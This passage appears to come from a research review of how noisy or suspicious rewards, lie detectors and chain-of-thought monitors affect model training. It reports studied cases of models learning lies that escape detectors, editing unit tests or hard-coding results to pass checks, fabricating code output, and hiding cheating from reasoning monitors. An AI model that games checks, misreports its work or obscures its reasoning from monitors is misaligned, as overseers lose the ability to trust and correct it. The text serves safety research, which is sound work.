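and setting twice this equal to 0.05 gives n = 512. At that point, the measured difference has the right sign about 98% of the time. HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from the chip company Nvidia, has 40,500 questions with two answers each, so 1,024 ratings would be a small part of a normal training set. A tilt of only 1 point would take 12,800 ratings of each style, which is still feasible for a large developer.

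The tilt contributes to the expected training step from the first rating onwards, whether or not the difference reaches the two standard errors that a statistician would use as the threshold for noticing it.

Raters' tastes differ, so one person's dislike of a style offsets another's liking for it. But as with panels of AI judges, reducing the overall tilt this way takes more raters, not just more ratings. If raters' tilts average zero in the wider population, with a standard deviation of 10 points, forty raters who do equal shares of the work would typically leave a pooled tilt of about 1.6 points, however many answers they rate. A single AI judge would typically leave about 10. The evidence on which cues people follow, however, suggests that the average tilt isn't zero for features such as fluency and apparent competence.

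### Experiments that flip rewards

Most experiments on noisy rewards use mathematics or code. They rely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer instead of a rater. Researchers can then corrupt the rewards deliberately and still measure the model's true performance.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 57,000 maths problems. They chose questions at random and reversed the reward for every answer to those questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With accurate rewards, the model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions reversed, it still reached 72.02%. Training collapsed at 50%, where, according to the formula,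 no signal remains.

This is good evidence for the cancellation argument. The noise was harsher than a rater's occasional slip, because each reversed question consistently rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones. Only training on other questions could cancel that effect, and it did because the model uses the same parameters for every question. But the tolerance for noise depended on the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did worse even with accurate rewards and tolerated noise poorly.

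*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a smaller result that points the same way, from training Qwen3 8B on difficult science questions. The peak score was 0.540 for the untrained model, 0.600 after training with accurate rewards, and 0.603 with 30% noise. The test had only 198 questions, so the last two scores differ by less than one question. The paper includes the caveat that one model and two noise levels can't establish a general threshold.

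Zhu and Kang (2026) disagree in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They found no safe level of noise. Noise rates of 20–30% already measurably hurt performance, and at 100% noise, accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, was 11.4% below that of the model trained on clean data. The model's reasoning also got shorter as noise increased, from 1,343 tokens to 932. Several algorithms meant to improve training didn't close the gap.

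The disagreement is partly over what counts as a small loss, since Lv and colleagues also reported a loss of nearly 4 points at 40%. The noise also differed. According to Egashira and colleagues, in some training runs Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with wrong ones from another language model. These errors differ from coin flips because a mistake that one model makes may be one that the trained model also tends to make. Training would then reward that mistake consistently.

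### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, though it should have stayed roughly the same if noise has no expected effect. Training on correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models, which come from other developers, gained little or got worse when trained on the same random rewards.

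Their explanation involves clipping, a safeguard in the training algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO reuses each batch of answers for several updates, and clipping keeps these updates small by tracking the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. In their setup, GRPO stops raising the probability of a token in a rewarded answer once this ratio passes 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a penalised answer once the ratio falls below 0.8.

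With coin-toss rewards, upward and downward pushes are equally strong on average. They cancel while the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is between 0.8 and 1.2, as in the derivation above. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes but leaves the downward ones, so the expected step lowers the token's probability. This limit matters much more for unlikely tokens. A token that starts at a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 can never reach it, because its limit would be 1.02. Shao and colleagues conjecture that random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

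Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python-style code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to over 90%. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards brought no reliable improvement, although individual runs varied a lot.

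Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, its rate fell to zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model's ability.

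They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only raised the model to a score it could already reach with a different prompt format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize such claims, arguing that training should at least beat what the untrained model can do with ordinary prompting.

Contamination may not explain all the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) proposes a mechanism for gains on uncontaminated tests. It also finds that clipping under random rewards makes a model's output more deterministic, but that this alone isn't enough to improve its scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

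The dispute only partly supports the sceptic. Coin-toss rewards carry no information about the answers, so any effect they had on Qwen did not come from favouring particular answers. But the derivation that noise has no expected effect assumes an unclipped update. With clipping, random suspicion might strengthen a model's existing habits. An agent that skipped a test might become more likely to admit it or more likely to bluff, depending on which it usually did already and not on the raters' beliefs about deception.

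### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums with several decimal numbers. Accurate rewards raise the share of correct answers on this task from about 20% to 90%. They then introduced errors into the checker. Some errors were random and affected 20% or 50% of either the right answers or the wrong ones. Others depended on the answer's content.

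Random errors delayed learning but barely affected the final score. Systematically rejecting right answers had much the same effect. In the most extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, after which both models got better at arithmetic.

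Systematically accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any number close enough to the right one, the models learned to get close and then stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", they learned to begin with that word, and again their accuracy levelled off too early. But when the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The models had learned to write something that looked like code, followed by a made-up result. This resembles an agent reporting on tests it never ran, although the study doesn't treat it as deception.

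The checker's error rate at the start didn't predict these outcomes. In one variant, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker would accept, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer. The checker then made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse. For key phrases, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was before training and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Phrases that went with bad answers led to collapse if they were common, but mostly faded away if they were rare.

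A suspicious rater can make both kinds of systematic error. If it distrusts an honest answer, that is like rejecting a right one, and it mostly teaches the model to be honest in a different way, provided raters accept one. If it misses a smooth lie, that is like accepting a wrong answer that contains the magic word. On this evidence, developers should worry more about missed lies than about false accusations, even though false accusations are far more common when lies are rare.

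Lv and colleagues ran an experiment that looks even more like rewarding the model's manner. They stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model for using 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "we know that". Its MATH-500 score still reached 70.21%, because in this model the phrases accompanied real reasoning. The score later fell because the model re-examined its conclusions so many times that it ran out of space before giving an answer.

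Patterned errors are probably normal outside the laboratory. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a real coding benchmark whose tests repeatedly pass bad solutions to the same tasks. Whether a model exploits such a pattern depends partly on how capable it is. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers an error can't be rewarded for it, so more capable models might be affected more.

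When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker on one training step in ten, the models that had levelled off recovered most of their lost accuracy. Preventing the "python" collapse took an accurate checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with right answers. The equivalent for the skipped test would be to compare some of the agent's reports with its log, which might make the reports honest again without removing their reassuring tone.

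### From sums to honesty

None of these experiments measured deception, so they can't show whether noisy suspicion changes how often a model lies, how visible its lies are, or how it behaves in other settings. The derivations apply to honesty ratings because they don't depend on what the reward is for, but the amount of noise a model can tolerate in practice may be different for those ratings.

People's skill at spotting lies is close to the minimum needed for training to work. In Bond and DePaulo's figures, people's true positive rate is only about nine points above their false positive rate. A perfect checker that randomly flipped about 45.5% of its verdicts would give the same signal. That error rate falls between the 40% at which the maths training still worked and the 50% at which it collapsed. A shared bias of 5 points would be more than half as large as the nine-point gap.

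The closest published test to a rating of honesty is another experiment by Lv and colleagues. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions from HelpSteer3, using reward models that agreed with human judgments of helpfulness 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o then compared the resulting models' answers to 200 questions. The model trained with the 85% reward model had a net win rate of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% reward model, but 25% over the one trained with the 65% reward model. If the errors were random flips, 65% accuracy would leave 30% of the signal, more than the 20% that was enough in mathematics. The 65% reward model also gave scores that were bunched together, which may explain some of the drop in performance. At least some of its errors probably also follow a pattern, because they come from what the reward model has learned.

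A maths model may also tolerate noisy rewards because almost any encouragement to reason step by step helps it. A model may not have an equally strong habit of honest reporting for noisy training to reinforce.

The sceptic is right that random suspicion does little more than slow training down, but only under fairly specific conditions. Among equally honest answers, suspicion must not depend on style once the developer has averaged over raters. There must be enough raters for their individual tastes to cancel out, and they must be right more often than wrong. The training method must also not distort their verdicts, as clipping and log-odds sometimes do.

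A developer can test the condition about style by taking answers in two different styles, all known from the logs to be honest, and comparing how often raters flag each style. With about 1,000 ratings per style, a difference of 5 percentage points would exceed two standard errors about four times in five.

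## Lie detectors used to label training data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) let an automatic lie detector influence which answers a model was rewarded for, then measured how often the trained model lied. It lied in under 10% to over 90% of its answers, depending on the detector and the training method.

### The data, the detector and the rewards

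Cundy and Gleave, of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, had language models write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 invented conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Each conversation lists several facts the assistant knows, including one it has a reason to hide. The user asks a question that touches on this fact, and the dataset supplies one truthful reply and one deceptive reply. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant describes the incident in the truthful reply, while in the deceptive one it claims that everything has been working normally and mentions a rise in usage.

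A judge can check each answer without relying on the detector because the conversation contains the facts. Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive if the earlier text directly contradicts it. This definition is conservative because a misleading omission might not qualify.

The detector is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. It reads the model's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text, from a layer halfway through the network. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the dataset, where they assumed an expert had already labelled the lies. They always took the activations from the original model, even when scoring the trained model's answers. The same answer to the same prompt therefore always gets the same score, and the trained model can lower its score only by writing something different. In this respect the detector resembles a person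 or an AI judge reading the answer.

Simulated labellers then compared the truthful and deceptive replies in the rest of the dataset. An expert judged the replies that the detector flagged, and a cheap labeller judged the others. The simulation gave each reply one of these rewards:

| Reply | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive | −1 | 2 |

In *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, a talk about the work, Cundy explains that the cheap labeller prefers deceptive answers because they can claim to have solved problems that the model can't solve, and the labeller can't check those claims. He adds that reviewing a coding agent's transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars, so a developer would want to save expert labour for the most suspicious cases.

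The rewards set the probability of each label through the Bradley-Terry rule. An unflagged lie is preferred to the truth 73% of the time. For a flagged lie, the paper gives 5%, which would require a reward gap of 3 points, but the gap is 2, so its formula gives 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rewards and gives 12%.

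Cundy and Gleave call this procedure SOLiD, for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors. The detector affects the model only through the preference labels and is not used during reinforcement learning, unlike the penalties that some developers have placed on a model's written reasoning.

### How often the trained models lied

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its answers, often when the context said that outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

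Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of learning from the labels. With GRPO, the algorithm used in many of the noisy-reward experiments, the model writes eight answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. This is called on-policy training, because the model learns from its own answers. With DPO (direct preference optimization), the model learns directly from the stored pairs and never tries out new answers, so the training is off-policy. The paper gives exact figures for three trained models, each tested on 100 prompts:

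| Training | Detector's true positive rate | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, lying rose abruptly to above 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. The exact threshold is uncertain, since an appendix to the same paper gives a figure nearer 60%.

DPO-trained models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic true positive rates, and their lying increased only gradually as the detector got worse. A model that lied exactly as often as the labels favoured lies would lie 73% of the time with a useless detector and 12% with a perfect one. At an 82% true positive rate, it would lie 23% of the time, not far above the DPO model's 15%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO learns the labels' general preference but largely fails to learn which lies escape detection,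 because it sees only one pair of answers per prompt.

Under GRPO, the amount of lying also depended heavily on the weight of the KL penalty. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when the weight was below 0.05 (λ above 20). Lying fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave increased the weight. With a detector that caught 91%, the weight made much less difference.

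At a weight of 0.001, the weakest setting described, the model gave every user almost the same reply. It said it was responding with caution and offered some vague initial findings, changing only a few words to suit the question. The model had learned to sound cautious without being honest. It also lied at the default weight of 0.1, used for the main comparison, where its answers were varied and fluent.

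The GRPO models trained with weak detectors also hid their lies. Nearly all their answers scored below the threshold the detector had used during labelling. However, many lies from the model trained with the 57% detector still scored well above truthful answers. A stricter threshold could have caught these lies, though it would also have flagged more honest answers.

### Did the model learn which lies escape?

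Suppose a model can't tell which of its lies the detector will flag. If the true positive rate is T, an average lie earns

2(1 − T) − T = 2 − 3T

The truth always earns a reward of 1, so lying earns less on average than honesty once T exceeds one third. If the reward model learns from comparisons instead of these numbers, the threshold rises to about 38%, above which lies on average win fewer than half of their comparisons with the truth.

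Both figures are far below the observed threshold of 60 to 75%. With the 57% detector, lies received an average reward of only 0.29 and won about 38% of their comparisons. Training on these averages alone should have made the model more honest. Instead, its lying rate rose from 22% to 93%, so it had probably learned to distinguish lies the detector misses from lies it catches. The low detector scores of its answers support this. The KL penalty can't explain the rise, because it pulled the model towards a reference version that seldom lied. As in the skipped-test example, lying increased even though the rater discouraged it on average.

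### Why the accurate detectors worked

Even when the detector caught 95% of lies, an undetected lie still earned the highest reward. According to the reweighting formula, strong pressure should favour such lies even if they start out rare. If a model lies 22% of the time and 5% of its lies go undetected, then at λ = 10, which corresponds to the default KL weight, the optimal policy would lie in more than 99% of its answers. GRPO doesn't follow the formula exactly, partly because it rescales the rewards within each group of answers, but that hardly seems enough to explain why the real model lied only 8% of the time.

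Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that the reward model saw too few undetected lies to learn to recognise them. The preference data had 58,500 pairs, so a detector that caught 95% of lies missed only about 2,900, compared with about 25,000 for one that caught 57%. The researchers checked this explanation with a second kind of reward model, trained to sort answers into the reward categories. This model correctly identified about 70% of undetected lies when the detector caught about 60% of lies, but almost none when the detector caught nearly all of them.

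This explanation predicts that a better reward model would make the policy less honest, and it did. Training with the second reward model, which could learn from each answer's true reward as well as noisy comparisons, produced mostly honest policies only when the lie detector's true positive rate was above about 75%. The threshold for the standard reward model was about 60%.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the full explanation. As the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the second reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's lying rose from about 25% to 90%. Strong training pressure might explain the difference, but they did not test this.

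The policies seem to have been honest partly because of what the reward model failed to learn. The 8% figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a developer who gathers more data or uses a more capable reward model might lose some of that honesty.

### Where the motive to lie came from

The incentive to lie came from the cheap labeller, which gave an undetected lie more reward than the truth. The detector only reduced reward, and in standard SOLiD it did so only for lies. The 93% figure therefore doesn't show that suspicion made an honest model deceptive.

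Without the detector, every lie would have earned 2 points and every truthful answer 1. The detector lowers the reward for each flagged lie by 3 points and doesn't change the reward for truthful answers. Under the reweighting formula, a deduction that affects only lies can never increase their share compared with training on the same labels without the deduction, but it can still make the remaining lies harder to detect.

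Checking this would require a run without any detector, which the main experiments in both papers lack. The formula gives a rough idea of what would happen. The table shows how often the optimal policy would lie if the model starts out lying 22% of the time, the detector catches 57% of its lies, and the reward model learns every reward perfectly. In the last column, an undetected lie earns 1, the same as the truth.

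| Pressure | No detector, lies earn 2 | Detector, undetected lies earn 2 | Detector, undetected lies earn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 43% | 26% | 13% |
| λ = 2 | 68% | 47% | 11% |
| λ = 5 | 98% | 95% | 11% |

The detector reduces lying at every level of pressure, but under strong pressure it barely helps as long as undetected lies earn more reward than the truth. Without that bonus, total lying halves, although the detector misses almost all the remaining lies. The condition without the bonus, shown in the last column, is closer to the ordinary worry about suspicious raters, who may not prefer lies but fail to notice some of them.

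Real raters do sometimes reward falsehoods, as the earlier work on sycophancy found. But in the experiments the detector works against a preference for falsehoods, so the results can't show whether distrust alone would increase lying.

Cundy and Gleave compare using a detector with spending the same amount of expert labour on random checks. Suppose one answer in ten is a lie, and the developer trains the detector on only 300 lies, which gives it a true positive rate of 80%. With random checks, the average reward for a lie would be about 1.5, more than for the truth. With the detector, the average reward for a lie would be −0.4. The comparison assumes that the model doesn't learn to avoid detection, but it shows why a developer might accept the risk of using a detector, especially when lies are rare.

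### Larger models

A larger model usually allows a more accurate detector, but it may also make a better reward model, which could learn more about the lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across models from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, extended the comparison to 405 billion. They used five Llama models and six Qwen models, and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that every policy moved about equally far from its reference model.

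With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter one. This downward trend was robust for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, but less certain for weaker ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the largest model only once per setting, so its figure could be off by a fair amount.

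The larger models were already more honest before training. The smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%, partly because small models often invent details. Training with the 99% detector therefore seems to have made the small model much more honest and the largest only a little more. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the reference model's own deception predicted undetected deception after reinforcement learning about as strongly as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. Larger reward models learned that preference better when the detector's true positive rate was 80% or lower, but the greater honesty of the larger reference models outweighed this.

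The study also used a stricter judge, which counted misleading omissions as deception. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70% detector, it recorded these changes over the course of training:

| Stage | Stricter judge | Earlier judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 23.5% |
| After imitating the preferred answers | 47% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74% | 57.5% |

Lying increased before reinforcement learning began, because the first stage trained the model to imitate answers the labellers had chosen, some of which were lies. The gap between the judges then widened. A person checked the 33 final answers on which they disagreed and sided with the stricter judge on 28. Many of these answers misled by omitting or downplaying something. The trained model's deception had therefore become harder for an AI judge to recognise too, and an evaluation that checked only for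 direct contradictions would have missed much of it.

### Penalising every flagged answer

In standard SOLiD, an expert protects honest answers that the detector flags by mistake. Both papers also test a version called SOLiD-Defer, which has no expert at this stage and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether the answer is true or false. This is the purest suspicion penalty in these experiments, because it depends only on the flag.

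The detector's mistakes now affect what the model learns. If F is the false positive rate, an average truthful answer earns 1 − 2F, while an average lie still earns 2 − 3T. For a model that can't tell which answers will be flagged, honesty pays better only if

T > (1 + 2F) / 3

If the detector has no false positives, it must catch more than one third of lies, the same threshold as before. If it flags half of all honest answers, it must catch more than two thirds.

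In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, SOLiD-Defer gave results similar to standard SOLiD for true positive rates between 50% and 90%. Above 90%, lying increased again, and one model trained with a detector at a 95% true positive rate lied much more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suspected that the reward model had learned more from the false positives about what triggers the detector.

Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't find that increase. In their runs, both versions led to undetected deception in roughly 10 to 20% of answers when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. This is weak evidence that false accusations are harmless, because most of these runs had hardly any. A detector trained on DolusChat made few mistakes on other DolusChat conversations.

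False positives became much more common when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on one dataset and used it on another. One source was MASK, a set of questions that put a model under pressure to lie. The other, TrueFalseFacts, consists of simple true and false statements. In a summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues give these false positive rates for detectors that caught 90% of the lies in DolusChat:

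| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not given |

Even within DolusChat, the lie detector became unreliable when it was trained on other models' answers and then applied to those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the Llama model's truthful answers as lies.

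The most informative test of SOLiD-Defer used a Llama model of the same size with a detector trained on MASK. At a true positive rate of 99%, this detector flagged roughly half of the honest answers, yet undetected deception stayed close to the level under standard SOLiD. This fits the arithmetic, since 99% is well above the required two thirds. Even with half of the honest answers punished, honest answers still win about 69% of comparisons, provided that the detector's mistakes on them are unrelated to whether it catches the paired lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that plainly honest answers may also have received higher rewards than ambiguous ones, but they didn't test this.

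The study reports no SOLiD-Defer runs with Qwen, so it doesn't show what a false positive rate of 67% would do. By the same arithmetic, honest responses would still receive more reward on average at that rate if the true positive rate were 90%. The advantage would disappear if the detector flagged nearly everything, as the transferred Qwen detectors did at their most sensitive settings.

Unaided people would do worse than any of these detectors. Bond and DePaulo's participants caught fewer than half of lies. Given how often they distrusted truths, they would need to catch more than 59% of lies for SOLiD-Defer's rewards to favour honesty. An average lie would earn 0.57 and an average truthful answer 0.23, so even a model that had not learned how to look innocent would earn more by lying. The bonus for undetected lies is again responsible. If an unflagged lie earned 1 instead of 2, the average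 lie would earn only 0.05, less than the average truthful answer.

SOLiD-Defer could also change how honest answers sound, since an honest answer gets a higher reward if it doesn't arouse suspicion. Neither paper measures whether hedging or other guarded answers replaced plain admissions. In the standard version, the smallest Qwen model's style did change, and it began nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately", usually followed by a formal phrase of disclosure. Many of those answers were truthful, but Hollinsworth and colleagues think the model had learned a style that got high rewards regardless of content.

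### Lies outside the detector's training

The true positive rates in these experiments were measured on lies from particular datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the detectors on lies that the Llama models had written themselves. The models had been instructed to deceive for most of these lies but told some without being asked. The detectors separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At the threshold in use, however, they flagged only 9% of the unprompted lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model.

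Some of those unprompted lies may barely count as lies. They mostly misled through omission, selective emphasis or invented details, and a few disclosed the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful answer did. An AI judge labelled them, so some could also be errors. But if a detector really caught only 9% of a model's lies, lies would earn an average of 1.73 under these rewards, and the model would gain from lying without learning anything about the detector.

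Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that developers train detectors on varied data that match the conversations they want to label. This would improve the true positive rate, but it would not show whether the effects of training the policies carry over to other situations. Both papers tested their policies on new DolusChat conversations, which had the same format and the same kind of secret as the training data.

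## Penalising incriminating reasoning in coding agents

The lie detector in the DolusChat experiments scored only what the model told its user. Many newer models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action, and a suspicious rater can read that too. In coding tasks, it often reveals more than what the model tells its user. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe a model, then OpenAI's most advanced, that learned two ways of getting past the tests on nearly every coding task during training. They used another model, GPT-4o, to look for the cheating. It caught 95% of cases when it could read the chain of thought, but 60% when it could see only the agent's actions and outputs.

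A developer who has such a monitor will be tempted to use it in the reward to penalise the agent for planning to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a test of this idea in March 2025.

### The penalty experiment

The researchers trained a less advanced agent on the same kind of task. The agent received a small codebase in which some unit tests (short programs that check whether code works) were failing, and it earned a reward if all of them passed. The prompt told it not to edit the tests, but nothing stopped it from doing so. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed the tests as the agent left them but failed the original versions.

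This measure doesn't depend on the monitor, but it gives only a lower bound on cheating because it misses tricks such as hard-coding the expected results. It also measures cheating rather than deception, since the agent can cheat without saying anything false. Still, an agent that passes tests by editing them misrepresents its work, much as it would by falsely reporting on a skipped test.

In the comparison run, the reward depended only on the tests. Cheating rose steadily, and the agent openly described it in its reasoning. By halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of the cheating. In the other run, the agent earned its reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing.

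The penalty partly worked. Throughout training, the penalised agent cheated less than the comparison agent and solved more tasks without cheating. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of that cheating.

As in the skipped-test example, selection alone could produce both effects. Suppose that without the penalty, 80 of an agent's 100 passing solutions are cheats and the monitor flags 76 of them. A penalty that removes every flagged solution and changes nothing else leaves 4 cheats and 20 genuine solutions. Cheats fall from 80% to 17% of passing solutions, and the monitor's catch rate falls from 95% to zero.

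Real training may not preserve that ratio of 4 to 20. Baker and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can shift the balance between the remaining good and bad behaviour towards whichever is easier to learn or earns more. An unflagged cheat earned the same reward as a genuine solution, whereas SOLiD gave a bonus for undetected deception. But editing a test is usually easier to learn than repairing the code.

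The researchers also compared the penalty with using the monitor as a filter, where an agent kept trying until the monitor accepted a solution, up to 32 attempts. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the comparison agent and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, accepted cheats from the penalised agent began to rise quickly, while they stayed rare for the comparison agent. By the midpoint, the comparison agent often failed to produce an accepted solution in 32 attempts. These failures make it less useful, but the developer can see from them that something is wrong. The penalised agent could always produce a solution that the monitor accepted.

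A developer could in principle stop training before this change and keep the early gains. Baker and colleagues could see when it happened only because their tasks had a separate check for cheating, which most training tasks lack.

### What the monitor couldn't see

The monitor in the penalty experiment had access to the agent's reasoning but not its edits. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), such crude cheating could go undetected only for that reason. The penalty applied only to signs of cheating in the reasoning, so an agent could avoid it completely while still editing the tests.

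A monitor that also read the actions would probably have caught many of these edits. The near-zero catch rate is therefore a poor estimate of how a better-informed monitor would perform, and the experiment doesn't show that penalties based on actions would fail in the same way.

This is more reassuring when a monitor can easily judge the actions. In the earlier test, GPT-4o missed 40% of the instances of two simple cheats when it saw only actions and outputs, and OpenAI points out that a planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code may be very hard to find just by reading. As the work gets harder to check, a monitor with full access depends more on the reasoning. However, Baker and colleagues think that complicated cheating may be harder to carry out without reasoning about it explicitly, though they expect that obstacle to weaken as models improve.

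### Reasoning that nobody penalised

The comparison run suggests that reasoning stays candid if nobody punishes it. In theory, there is a good reason to expect this. Write z for the reasoning and o for what the agent then does. If the reward depends only on o, the reweighting formula gives

P′(z, o) = P(z, o) · exp(λ r(o)) / Z

Among attempts that end in the same action, the factor exp(λ r(o)) is the same and cancels:

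P′(z | o) = P(z | o)

In the ideal case, training on the task reward can make a particular cheat far more common, but the reasoning behind it stays as candid as it was in the starting model. A penalty s(z) on the reasoning contributes another factor, exp(−λ s(z)), which doesn't cancel, so it makes the reasoning behind a given cheat less candid.

Real training doesn't always work this way. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In the coding task, the agent could pass by writing code that worked only for the two tests it had seen. In the maths task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. In the third task, the agent had to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and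 earned a reward whenever its translation compiled, even if the translation had no real content.

The study measures how much the reasoning reveals with conditional mutual information, written I(Y; Z | X). Here it is the amount that the reasoning Z tells a reader about whether the output is a cheat, Y, beyond what the prompt X already tells. If δ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

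δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

With 0.02 nats of information (nats are the unit used with natural logarithms), reading the reasoning can add at most 20 percentage points of accuracy, and with zero nats it adds nothing. Anwar and colleagues couldn't compute this quantity without labelled cheats, so they tracked how much information the reasoning carries about the output in general. This is an imperfect substitute because a chain of thought might contain detailed information about a program's layout but none about whether the program cheats.

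Under the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in the maths and Lean tasks, where the agent wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then used the loophole. Adding a penalty from the monitor made the reasoning less informative in all three tasks, and the monitor's accuracy fell further. Cheating rose more slowly with the penalty than without it, as expected from OpenAI's result. In the coding task, cheating declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then rose again as the agent learned to evade the monitor.

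A separate AI judge rated, from 0 to 4, how fully the final models' reasoning accounted for their answers. The penalty raised this score from 0.8 to 1.7 in the coding task and from 2.1 to 3.3 in the maths task, and left it almost unchanged in Lean. So reasoning can seem more complete while becoming less useful for detecting cheating.

The harm came from rewarding innocent-looking reasoning, but a reward based on the same monitor's verdicts can have the opposite effect. Anwar and colleagues added a bonus for reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict, whether "cheating" or "not cheating". In the coding and maths tasks, this kept the monitor accurate even with the penalty still in place. However, this bonus requires knowing whether each output is actually cheating, which developers often don't know. A second bonus, for reasoning that made the output easier to predict, didn't require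 that knowledge and kept the monitor about as accurate on those two tasks. With the second bonus, the agent unlearned cheating in the coding task and never started cheating in the maths task.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, left the monitor out of training. They trained three larger open models on three tasks, each with a faulty reward that contradicted the instructions. In the first task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model earned reward for exceeding it. In the second, the instructions called for correct code, but the model earned reward for code that passed some tests and failed others. In the third, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, and earned more for favouring the one from Google's Gemini model.

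Models trained on faulty rewards cheated 87% of the time on average, while control models trained on correct rewards cheated 5% of the time. The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating. Most of the reasoning was about how to follow the instructions, although the output then broke them. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. A more capable monitor did only slightly better, so the reasoning probably lacked the information needed to detect the cheating.

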